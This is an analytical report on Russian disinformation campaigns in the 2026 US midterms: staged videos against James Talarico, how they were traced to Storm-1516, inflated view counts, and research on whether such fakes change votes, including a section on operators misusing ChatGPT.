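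Gordon wrote in October that the Kremlin no longer needs a troll factory, because most of its bots are now AI chatbots that it creates by the thousand. Two Six found no sign of a surge in new bots and thought that operators were mostly repurposing old accounts. About one in seven of the accounts its models flagged did not belong, but errors of that size would hardly hide a vast new population of bots. The study could have entirely missed chatbots that pose as Americans and talk only about American politics, so Gordon may be right about those.

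At its height in 2016, the troll factory's approximately 400 employees produced almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly alone averaged roughly 650 articles a week in 2023. These figures overstate the website's relative productivity, because the trolls also maintained fake personas and argued with real Americans, which is slower than rewriting the news. Storm-1516 is thought to include former employees of the troll factory, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

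### What the operators asked ChatGPT to do

Outside researchers usually see only the finished fake, but an AI company can also see what the operators typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that the company named "Dark Clark". The campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It had no known role in the midterms, but it gives an unusually close view of how Russian operators divide work between people and software.

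The operation's centrepiece was the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation that studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The Russians seem to have controlled it through an invented person. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these researchers, not ChatGPT, appear to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims in this material spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

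The accounts asked ChatGPT for some fakes, but they seem to have used it mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Linvill told NPR that the "underlings" wanted to do less work, "in the same way that a lot of us use AI", and that this helped to get them caught. OpenAI found that they had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so anything they wrote about their own success may be unreliable.

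One of their reports described impersonating a regional education authority in Peru to trick schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera supporters from entry. NPR reported that this was the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had found. The essential step was deceiving a school with a forged identity, which people could do long before ChatGPT.

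In August OpenAI banned another group of Russian accounts, which were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. Much of its academic work seems to have been written by other people and published under the wrong names, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts that would bring readers to the site. They did not use spectacular deepfakes or a huge bot network (Paganini, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 2026).

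### The route to an audience

These cases support the main argument against overstating AI's role, which is that making a fake was never the hard part. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, made this argument in May 2024 in an NPR story carried by LAist. He said AI helps operators produce more and translate better, but they will struggle without "distribution systems" that put the material before people in a credible way. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI similarly concluded that Rybar's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI content.

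OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells generative AI tools. But the fabricated Talarico videos also support the conclusion, since they depended on three large X accounts for an audience.

Fakes made without AI have also spread widely, including the false Walz video and the staged footage of ballots being torn up in Bucks County. The Bucks County footage seems to have required only some paper, a camera and someone to tear the ballots. Both videos exploited a suspicion that many viewers already had, and better images would have added little to their effect.

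AI can still help an operation reach people when it needs good English to get articles past editors. In the same October report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Linvill told NPR that AI had given these operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. Good English matters less to Storm-1516, whose influencers write their own posts.

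AI can also keep a fake in circulation for longer. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who make political content in India and people who counter propaganda in Taiwan, concluded that AI was more useful for working across languages and formats and for evading detection by people and software than for deception. DC Weekly's rewritten articles, for example, were harder to trace because a search for their wording no longer led to the originals, although a few contained notes that revealed the use of AI.

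### Which steps became cheaper

In the Texas case, AI helped with only a small part of the work. People probably still chose the former pupil and prepared an account in his name, and the bots that shared the fabricated videos are a much older tool. The AI-generated likeness was new, but it probably saved the operation little, since it had run without one in 2024.

Generative AI has helped Matryoshka more than Storm-1516. Matryoshka's operators make large numbers of short clips, and AI has reduced the cost of the script, translation and voice for each one. Storm-1516 can also make more videos than before, but each still needs an account with a large American following to post it, and no published research suggests that AI has made those accounts easier to find or cheaper to hire.

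## How the fakes were traced to Russia and what was done about them

Researchers attributed the fabricated videos about James Talarico to Storm-1516 using traces on X, without having seen anyone make them. An American hoaxer could have left many of the same traces, so a clue is useful only if it would be hard for someone else to produce.

To call a clip "Russian", analysts also have to connect it to an operation, the operation to the people who run it, and those people to the Russian state. The posts on X help with the first connection. The evidence for the other two comes from sanctions documents and hacked messages, most of it older than the 2026 campaign.

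### The clues in the Texas case

The best clue is that the three large accounts that spread the false accusation had already shared other Storm-1516 stories. If most of the staged videos they post come from Storm-1516, a new one probably does too. But if they post any rumour that makes a Democrat look bad, they could also have picked up a home-made hoax. Published reports on the case don't give the proportion of the accounts' staged videos that came from Storm-1516.

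The staging also matched the false story about Tim Walz in 2024, with a supposed former pupil accusing a Democratic candidate of abuse. That story received national coverage, so a copycat could have imitated it. Darren Linvill gave Michigan Public a more useful list of "tells" in 2024, which included the operation's use of particular actors. A copycat would find it much harder to hire the same actors than to reuse a plot. Face swaps make this clue harder to use, and nobody has publicly reported recognising an actor in the Texas videos.

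The account that posted the fakes was new, but that is almost no evidence of Russian involvement, because anyone who wants to smear a candidate anonymously will probably open a new account. The stolen name and the month of waiting suggest planning and make a prankster less likely, but an American political operative could plan just as carefully.

X's proxy notice is even weaker evidence. Many people use a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy for privacy or at work. The notice means that the "United States" on the profile might be false, but it doesn't show where the user really was. X can also flag a connection by mistake, which is presumably why it says only that the user "may" be using a proxy.

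The immediate shares by the 15 bots are good evidence of coordination but weaker evidence that Storm-1516 was responsible, because people can buy that sort of help. The link to Storm-1516 would be much stronger if the same bots had promoted its earlier stories, but NPR did not report that they had.

Linvill had stronger initial evidence for the fake 2024 video of ballots being destroyed in Bucks County. He told Michigan Public that it came from an account his team knew, which had "originated Storm-1516 narratives before." The same account had shared a false accusation against Walz the previous week. In Texas the first account had no such history, so the attribution depends much more on the accounts that came next. The operators may have learned to start with an account that had no links to earlier fakes, or they may have run out of old accounts.

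DFRLab used the same method in its study of the Baltic campaign. It began with X accounts that researchers had already connected to Storm-1516 and found that these accounts had started or helped spread four falsehoods that summer. This method finds new material efficiently, but mistakes can accumulate. If researchers wrongly add an account to the list, its later posts start to look Russian too, and researchers can then wrongly link other accounts that share those posts to the operation. Several teams attributed the Texas videos to Storm-1516, but their agreement strengthens the attribution only to the extent that they did not all start from the same list.

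Identifying a fake as Russian is often easier than identifying which Russian operation made it. A researcher interviewed by VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, said that analysts distinguish the operations by their behaviour, but that their content and tactics overlap a lot. The researcher also thought the operations were organisationally related, because they share similar infrastructure. A shared server might therefore be good evidence that a fake is Russian, but it would do little to show whether Storm-1516 or Doppelgänger made it.

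Analysts do not always find enough evidence to identify who was responsible. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 manipulation incidents in 2025 and left 65% unattributed, according to a summary by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Many of these may have been Russian, but the service evidently did not treat a pro-Kremlin message as sufficient proof.

### What the confidence levels mean

Graphika attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 with "high confidence". The AP's headline, as MPR News published it, called the Texas and Ohio videos "likely from Russia". AFP wrote that the celebrity clips "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka. These differences in wording don't necessarily mean that Graphika was the most certain and AFP the least.

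US intelligence agencies' written standards define "likely" as a probability of roughly 55 to 80%, while "confidence" describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that something is only likely. Neither Graphika nor the AP said it was following those standards, so converting their words into percentages would be a mistake.

AFP was describing a different operation, so its caution doesn't apply to the Texas case. The AP was covering two videos, and "likely" is a sensible word for the pair because the evidence for the Ohio newscast is weaker, with no timeline in the public accounts of who shared it. For the Texas video alone, the old script and the familiar amplifiers together justify a stronger word, although this is still a judgement about the operation and not about who in Moscow approved the video.

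### From Storm-1516 to military intelligence

The most detailed official evidence about who is behind such fakes dates from 31 December 2024, when the US government imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its director, Valery Korovin. The centre is a Moscow organisation founded by the ultranationalist writer Alexander Dugin. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directed and helped to finance the centre's disinformation about the 2024 election.

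The GRU's money helped maintain at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. It also helped pay for a server for generative AI tools and the rent on the apartment that housed it. The centre wanted its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work.

The Treasury said the centre had manipulated a video to produce "baseless accusations" about a 2024 vice-presidential candidate, which fits the fabricated story about Walz. But the Treasury did not mention Storm-1516, so evidence connecting the centre to it has to come from other sources.

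Much of the evidence comes from data that hackers took from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff whose work NewsGuard counts as part of the operation. The hackers published the data, and journalists reported on it in November 2026, a week after the midterms. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026), an article for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, confirmed that the centre had financed Dougan. The files also showed that an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent him proof of payment for his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier media reports had identified Khoroshevsky as a member of GRU Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political influence operations.

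The Insider examined the same archive. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, wrote that the officer, whose name also appears as Khoroshenky, worked under cover as a deputy director of the centre. In May 2022 he asked Dougan to post two links promoting a debunked conspiracy theory about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan posted them immediately. The Treasury had described a "GRU officer and CGE affiliate" (CGE is the centre) who gave orders to Korovin in 2024. The Treasury did not name him, but he could well be the same man.

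The hacked files need some caution, because whoever stole them could have altered or added documents. A wholesale forgery seems unlikely, though, since two newsrooms examined the files and they contain a great deal that would be tedious to invent, such as Dougan borrowing money so that his bank balance would satisfy the migration authorities. The files also agree with the Treasury's account, but this is not fully independent corroboration because a forger could have read the sanctions announcement.

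A bigger limitation is that the payment records are from 2022 and 2023, while the earliest stories that Clemson and the French service VIGINUM attribute to Storm-1516 are from August 2023. Lyndell writes that by 2026 Dougan had become "largely forgotten" and was short of money. He was still in contact with Korovin in March of that year, but in the exchange Lyndell quotes, Korovin was trying to calm him down about internet censorship. The files are good evidence that a GRU officer paid for some of the websites behind the operation, but they do not show that the GRU ordered the fabricated Texas video or that Dougan was involved in it.

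DFRLab relies on others' public attribution of Storm-1516 to the GRU, and says the cloned websites and logos in the Baltic campaign are characteristic of it. These are weak evidence on their own, because Doppelgänger, which a private consultancy runs, also clones websites, and Matryoshka routinely borrows logos. DFRLab also mentions technical ties between Storm-1516 and Project Lakhta, the disinformation organisation of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the troll factory. This need not conflict with the GRU evidence, since Prigozhin died in August 2023 and some of his former staff may have continued their work for someone else.

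### Russia's denials

The Russian embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters or the AP about the 2026 campaign, though Landay and the AP noted that Moscow has denied earlier interference. None of the coverage includes a Russian rebuttal of the Texas evidence, such as another explanation for the accounts involved. Moscow would be expected to deny involvement whether or not it was responsible, so a general denial does not change the assessment much.

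Dougan's private reaction is more revealing than his public claim never to have heard of "Storm". When The Washington Post reported in October 2024 on his cooperation with the GRU, he sent the article to all his friends and wrote of its picture, "God damn, but I love that photo." He also became convinced that a close friend had leaked the information, and considered suing him. People do not usually accuse a friend of leaking something untrue, although Dougan may have meant that only some of the details were accurate.

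### The bots that supposedly fell silent

People easily misread this kind of evidence, as they did in mid-October after Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Within a day of the last strike, on 11 October, posts on X claimed that accounts run from Russia had gone quiet in communities supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views in total, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

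The chart most often cited as proof was genuine. It came from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. That traffic comes mostly from Yandex's crawler, the software that visits websites to index them for its search engine, and the crawler stops when Yandex goes offline. The chart does not count social media accounts, and "bot" here does not mean a fake voter. One version, with 674,000 views, put Reform UK's logo next to the chart, which contains no data about the party.

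Graphika tested the claims against the communities it already tracked. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the claims lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces, where one would expect a Yandex outage to affect ordinary users.

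By then, politicians and journalists had repeated the story. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted an unsourced chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%, though he added the caveat "if confirmed". Le Parisien repeated his claim the next day. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian president telling a conference in Warsaw that there was less hate online "because there were fewer bots". Antibot4Navalny, which had no obvious reason to protect pro-Russian bots, told Allnutt that the Cloudflare chart had little to do with propaganda accounts.

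Graphika's figures do not rule out a small effect. If 15 Russian accounts among a thousand had stopped posting, the change would be too small to distinguish from normal weekly variation. Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, reports that a later Ukrainian study by the group CAT-UA found a drop in pro-Kremlin messaging on 8 and 11 October, the days when strikes halted two of the data centres. The drop appeared in three of the five topics the group tracked. She describes this as indirect evidence of a partial dip.

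This is not very strong evidence. If each topic were as likely to fall as to rise on any given day, independently of the other topics and days, at least three of the five would fall on both days about 10% of the time. Real topics also tend to move together, which makes such coincidences more common. A large drop would be more convincing than a small one, but it could still come from Russian users who had lost their internet services.

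An internet outage can help show where a network's operators are if researchers already know which accounts to watch. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* describes an Iranian network that posted about British politics until Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025, then vanished for 16 days. Cyabra, the Israeli company that reported this, tracked the network's own posts instead of inferring its silence from general internet traffic. This is much better evidence of where the operators were, but it doesn't show who employed them.

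The midterm operations clearly survived the Yandex strikes, since the false Talarico videos appeared nine days after the last strike. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise had put its AI server in an apartment in 2024, and if it still worked that way, a fire at a Yandex data centre would have made little difference. The mistaken claim also did harm, because it treated large communities of Trump supporters as Russian inventions. Most of the people in them are real, and such an accusation gives them good reason to distrust later attributions that are better founded.

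### What X removed

Within about two days, by late Wednesday 21 October, X had suspended the account that first posted the fabricated Texas videos and one of the three large accounts that spread them. NPR reported that the other two large accounts had taken down their posts. The suspensions and deletions removed the most important part of the distribution, but only after the videos had circulated for a day or more.

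X also removed the first posts of the false Ohio newscast and suspended the users who posted them. The AP reported that X did this because they had violated the platform's rules, so the suspensions are not evidence that X had traced the videos to Russia. X has information that outside researchers lack, including login records and IP addresses. If it had published a finding based on that information, it could have settled questions that the proxy notice leaves open.

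Copies were still online on 27 October. Suspending an account removes its posts, but not copies that other users have uploaded. X would have to find each copy separately, and small edits to a video can make automatic matching harder. Deletion also makes research harder unless someone has saved the posts first. DFRLab archived the Baltic posts it cited, so readers can still check them.

Platforms can label a fake instead of removing it. X does this mainly through Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write. A note becomes visible to everyone only after enough contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This protects ordinary posts from partisan labelling, but it takes time, and when the fake is a smear against a Democrat, some people who dislike Democrats have to agree that the story is false.

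In *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*, Stephanie Baker explained why so few of the nearly 200 suspected Storm-1516 posts and videos she had found were fact-checked in real time. Staged videos have most of their effect early, so a correction that arrives after the influencers' followers have moved on mainly helps people who look the story up later.

### Official warnings in 2024 and 2026

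In October 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, issued a joint statement blaming Russia for the false Bucks County video. The statement came about a day after the video began to spread, almost as quickly as the researchers had responded. The agencies called the video part of a broader effort by Moscow to "raise unfounded questions" about the election's integrity.

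By the time the agencies issued their statement, county officials had already debunked the video and it had been viewed hundreds of thousands of times. The agencies added an attribution that could draw on secret intelligence, but they published none of that intelligence, so the public had to take their word.

Coverage of the 2026 videos mentions nothing comparable. CISA did not respond when the AP asked about the Texas and Ohio fakes. NPR and Reuters did not report any agency publicly naming Russia as the source of a particular clip. An agency might have issued a statement later or with little publicity, but voters following the main news coverage that week would not have seen one. They heard about the classified assessment only because two Democratic lawmakers described it to reporters.

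European governments were more direct. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025 over attempted interference in its federal election, and Hock reports that the EU sanctioned several people responsible for Storm-1516 that year.

In the United States, the Trump administration had by then dismantled much of the machinery behind the 2024 statements:

- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in a memo of 5 February 2025. The memo said this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization" of the department.
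- CISA put employees who had worked on election misinformation on leave the same month. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had told senators at her confirmation hearing that the agency had strayed far from its mission.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation in April 2025. He said that it and its predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, had cost more than $50 million a year and had silenced Americans.
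- Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its remaining functions elsewhere in her office. She called the centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

The reasons given are duplicated work and alleged censorship. The argument about duplication has some merit, since several agencies did study the same Russian operations. But a plan to remove duplication would normally leave one agency clearly in charge, and in 2026 the AP could not get an answer from the agency that used to comment.

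Renée DiResta, who helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, disputes the censorship claim. Stanford researchers started the project, which critics have portrayed as a proxy for government censors. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the Global Engagement Center sent the project 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. Her team thought nine were worth raising with a platform. The platforms made their own decisions, and none of the tips included a request for censorship.

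DiResta is defending her own work, but the Republican congressman Jim Jordan has released the underlying documents. They are good evidence against the charge that the centre used her project to suppress Americans' posts. They don't resolve every complaint about the centre, which had also given money to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group whose ratings discouraged advertisers from using some conservative American websites. The grant was for work abroad, but conservatives' objections to it are understandable.

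Bondi's memo also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The act requires people working for foreign governments to disclose that work. Because of the memo, an American who takes $100 to post a fake video probably has less to fear from prosecutors, though such a payment might not have led to charges before either, particularly if the influencer did not know where the money came from.

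In the Texas case, Clemson and Graphika named Storm-1516 within about a day, as fast as the three agencies were in 2024, so the cuts did not slow attribution. The lack of a statement from the Trump administration may have had more effect on who believed the attribution. A Republican voter who distrusts university researchers and public radio might still have listened if the administration had said that Russia fabricated an accusation against a Democrat.

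## How many people saw the material and whether it changed votes

Alethea counted about 857,000 views on X within 24 hours for one of the fabricated videos about James Talarico. No published figure shows, even roughly, how many of those viewers were Texans who had not yet voted.

### From views to voters

According to X's help pages, a post gains a view whenever a logged-in user sees it in the home feed, search results or a profile. A person who sees it on a laptop and again on a phone can add two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts.

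X has one measure of views that doesn't require anyone to play the video, and another that requires at least two seconds of playback with at least half of the player visible. Videos in the feed usually start by themselves, so a user who pauses while scrolling can be counted under the second measure too. NPR did not specify which measure Alethea used.

Engagement is somewhat more informative than views because a user has to like, repost or reply to the post. But a user may reply that the video is an obvious fake, and operators can manufacture likes as well as views. Oremus and Jiménez wrote that in the 2025 study of 135 Matryoshka posts, the 134 that drew little attention got most of their likes and reposts from a network of bots.

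The number of different people who saw a post would be more useful than either measure, but only the platform can count them properly. Outsiders see the total number of views and cannot tell whether 800,000 views came from 800,000 people or from 200,000 people who each saw the post four times.

Judging the effect on a Senate race also requires knowing where the viewers live. Profile locations are unreliable because users can enter anything. X has better location data, but none of the coverage of the midterm fakes breaks down viewers by state.

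### Two hundred thousand views in an hour

Matryoshka's posts on X typically showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg found that these figures were inflated, Meduza reported. A clip could collect as many as 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Political Wire quotes Bloomberg as saying that the operators had deployed "an army of bots" to raise the counts.

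Two hundred thousand views in an hour, or about 56 a second, is suspiciously fast for posts from accounts that few real people had any reason to follow. Posts from unknown accounts do occasionally spread widely, but usually because people react to them and X then shows them to more users. These posts lacked the reactions that would normally explain so many views.

The sudden stop is even harder to explain with real viewers. Interest in a popular post usually fades gradually, as people in other time zones wake up and late reposts bring in a few more readers. A drop from dozens of views a second to none looks more like the end of an automated batch job.

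The near absence of likes also suggests that views were faked. If only one real viewer in a thousand had liked a clip, 200,000 views would have produced 200 likes. Some people watch political videos without reacting, and a bad fake may get fewer likes than most posts, but it is implausible that an audience of that size would leave almost none. Views are probably also easier to fake than likes, because software only has to load the post, while a like shows the name of the account that left it.

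The view counts might have stopped rising because X hid the posts. Antibot4Navalny said in 2025 that the platform had "more or less learned to suppress posts like these" and that few users saw them, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Suppression could explain why a count froze after an hour, but not how the post got 200,000 views without likes. Bots could also have run up the number while X kept the post out of real people's feeds.

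Likes offer a rough way to estimate the real audience. Suppose ordinary political posts get one like for every 100 views. A Matryoshka clip with 20 likes would then have had about 2,000 real views, even if its counter showed 200,000. The ratio is only an illustration, and any likes from bots would make the estimate too high. Still, the method suggests an audience in the thousands or lower, since an audience in the hundreds of thousands would have to like the clip far less often than viewers usually do.

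Adding up a campaign's views is also a mistake, because the counts are inflated. The first celebrity clips, in which actors appear to make false accusations against Democrats, went out in at least eight posts on 11 and 12 September, according to The Insider. If eight posts had each reached 200,000 views, the total would have been 1.6 million, higher than any published figure for the fabricated Texas videos. Yet the clips might have reached fewer voters than a single post by one of the three Texas influencers.

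### The Texas figures

Three view counts have been published for the fabricated Talarico videos. Shalev wrote that one video had passed 500,000 views by Wednesday 21 October, without giving a source. NPR reported that one of the two videos drew roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, by Alethea's count. According to Meduza, NBC News found that one post had more than 1.3 million views.

The three figures may be the same count recorded at different times as it rose, but they may also cover different posts. Alethea's figure is for a video that appeared at one time or another in at least four posts, the original and those of the three large accounts, so Alethea may have added several posts together. NBC's figure is for a single post, and nothing in the coverage identifies it as one that Alethea counted.

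All four posts were gone by late Wednesday. The 1.3 million views NBC found could have been on one of them if NBC checked before it was removed; otherwise, they must have been on another copy.

Adding the figures to get more than 2.1 million views could count many of the same views twice. The safer claim is that at least one post with a fabricated accusation against Talarico passed 1.3 million views.

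The Texas views are more likely than Matryoshka's to include many real people, because the influencers had real followings and the 15 bots that shared the first post were far too few to produce such a total by themselves. But someone could have bought views for these posts too, and nobody has published an hour-by-hour count like Bloomberg's. The numbers of likes and replies would help show whether the views were real, but the coverage does not include them.

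A count of 1.3 million views is large but not exceptional for an attack on Talarico. In March, seven months before the election, a single post from the Republican National Committee's research account also had 1.3 million views, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The post used a podcast remark of his about transgender children, which the site says the party quoted dishonestly.

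Some earlier Russian fakes drew many more views. A fabricated 2024 story that Kamala Harris had injured someone in a hit-and-run drew 7 million views on X alone (Salon, 2024). The largest figure for the Texas case is less than a fifth of that, although Talarico was running in one state and Harris was running nationally.

Texas has about 9% of the US population. If all 1.3 million views had come from Americans, spread evenly across the country, about 117,000 would have come from Texas. At two views per person, that would be about 58,000 people, or 0.3% of the state's 19.2 million registered voters.

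This estimate may be too low, because Texans were probably more interested in their own Senate race than other Americans were. If half of the views came from Texas, the same calculation gives 325,000 people, or 1.7% of registered voters. Bots, foreign users and people who saw the post more than once would lower that number. These are guesses about where the views came from, and only X could replace them with data.

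Even the higher number would include everyone who scrolled past the post. It would also include many followers of partisan accounts who had never considered voting for a Democrat, and some Texans who had already voted.

### How far a fake travels

Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator, proposed a way to compare operations without relying on view counts. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), which the Brookings Institution published while he worked at Graphika, ranks them in six categories by how far their material spreads from the accounts that planted it. A "breakout" occurs when a new community picks up the material. The examples below apply his definitions to cases from the Russian campaigns, and some placements are debatable.

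| Category | What happens | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | The fabricated Talarico videos in their first hours |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out | Matryoshka's celebrity deepfakes |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms | The false Harris hit-and-run story, which also circulated on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube |
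| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | No known case among the midterm fakes |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | The fake USAID video that Elon Musk reposted |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | The Peruvian school event about Ukraine that followed a forged request |

The Talarico videos reached at least Category 2 once the large accounts had posted them. They would belong in Category 3 if different communities on Facebook or TikTok also shared them, but published reports focus on X. National news coverage does not move them to Category 4, because the outlets presented the accusation as fake.

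The scale avoids some of the problem of fake views, since bots that load a post 200,000 times do not move it into a new community. It also shows why the USAID video mattered more than the 134 posts that failed. However, an operation can reach Category 2 just by opening accounts on two platforms, as Matryoshka's operators do. And because the scale measures only how far a story spreads, a high category does not show that the people it reached believed it.

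### What exposure did in 2016

The best study of voters who encountered Russian accounts concerns the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans during the campaign. The respondents had agreed to have their answers linked to their Twitter accounts, so the researchers could work out which posts from Russian accounts had appeared in each person's feed, either directly or through a repost by someone they followed.

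One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and people who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Because exposure was so concentrated, the typical respondent saw far fewer than four a day.

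The researchers then compared respondents' political attitudes before and after exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in people's positions, polarisation or voting.

This is good evidence against a large effect, because the researchers followed the same people over time and measured what had been in their feeds instead of relying on their memories. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because few respondents had seen much Russian material, which leaves little data on the people it was most likely to affect, and a shift of a few voters in a thousand would have been too small to detect. The study also left out Facebook and the stolen Democratic emails, which got far more press coverage than the trolls.

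Most of the 2016 posts came from accounts posing as Americans and arguing about politics day after day, while the fabricated Talarico videos made a single shocking accusation two weeks before an election. A person might ignore hundreds of partisan posts and still remember one story about child abuse. But exposure was probably uneven, as it was in 2016, because partisan influencers mostly reach partisans. The Texans most likely to see the videos were therefore already among the least likely to vote for Talarico.

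### Experiments with propaganda and deepfakes

Experiments are less reassuring. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested six real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns on 8,221 Americans, along with articles that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote to argue for the same claims. Of the people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions to the model or threw out its poor articles, the AI text was at least as persuasive as the original.

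An increase of about 20 percentage points is enormous by the standards of political persuasion, but participants gave their opinion immediately after being shown an article, before anyone had contradicted it. The claims were about foreign affairs, such as the conflict in Syria, on which many Americans have no firm view. Changing a voter's choice between a Democrat and a Republican is much harder.

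*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, advertising and other campaign contact. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes had an effect when measured immediately, but the effect had usually faded by election day.

The two findings are compatible if people readily accept new claims about unfamiliar subjects but rarely abandon their party. A false accusation against a candidate falls between these cases. It is a new claim, as in Goldstein's experiment, but about someone most voters already like or dislike because of his party.

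Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* that deepfake videos were about as convincing as fake audio and text. They invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren and presented them in all three forms. They made the videos with an impersonator and a face swap, a method close to the one Linvill describes for Storm-1516. Nearly half of the participants, who were broadly representative of Americans, believed that the events in the videos had happened.

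A written version of the false accusation against Talarico might therefore have been about as believable as the video. This does not mean that half of the people who saw the Texas video believed it, because participants in an experiment watch what the researchers give them, while X users can scroll on, read the replies or notice that the account is a month old.

A warning may not stop a deepfake from influencing viewers, either. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most of the participants who were warned beforehand that the video was fake still relied on it when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning.

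The result is relevant to Texas because many people there probably saw the video together with a denial. But Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that the task encouraged participants to use the video, because the questions were about it. Their experiments also used confessions, whereas the Texas video showed a supposed victim. A viewer who learns that the "victim" is a stolen identity, and that the real man called Talarico a great teacher, has much more information than a warning label provides.

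### Reinforcement, anger and turnout

Darren Linvill's view that the fakes reinforce existing beliefs and Lisa Kaplan's that they stir up emotions to affect turnout lead to different predictions.

In Linvill's view, a Texan who disliked Talarico might dislike him more after seeing the false accusation, pass it on to friends and become less willing to believe anything good about him. This would not change the vote count if that person was going to vote Republican anyway. Researchers would have to ask people how strongly they hold their views to detect it. The Twitter study found that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, which is consistent with Linvill's view. But people also choose whom to follow, so strong Republicans would have seen more material they agreed with even if it had no effect on them.

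The effect Kaplan describes could matter in a close race without changing anyone's preference. It might lead an angry Republican who would have stayed home to vote, or a disgusted Democrat to stay home.

The same emotions could also work against the operators. A Talarico supporter who heard that Russia had faked an abuse claim might have been angry enough to vote, or to bring a neighbour along. Neither NPR's report nor the other coverage of the case offers evidence on whether any of this happened.

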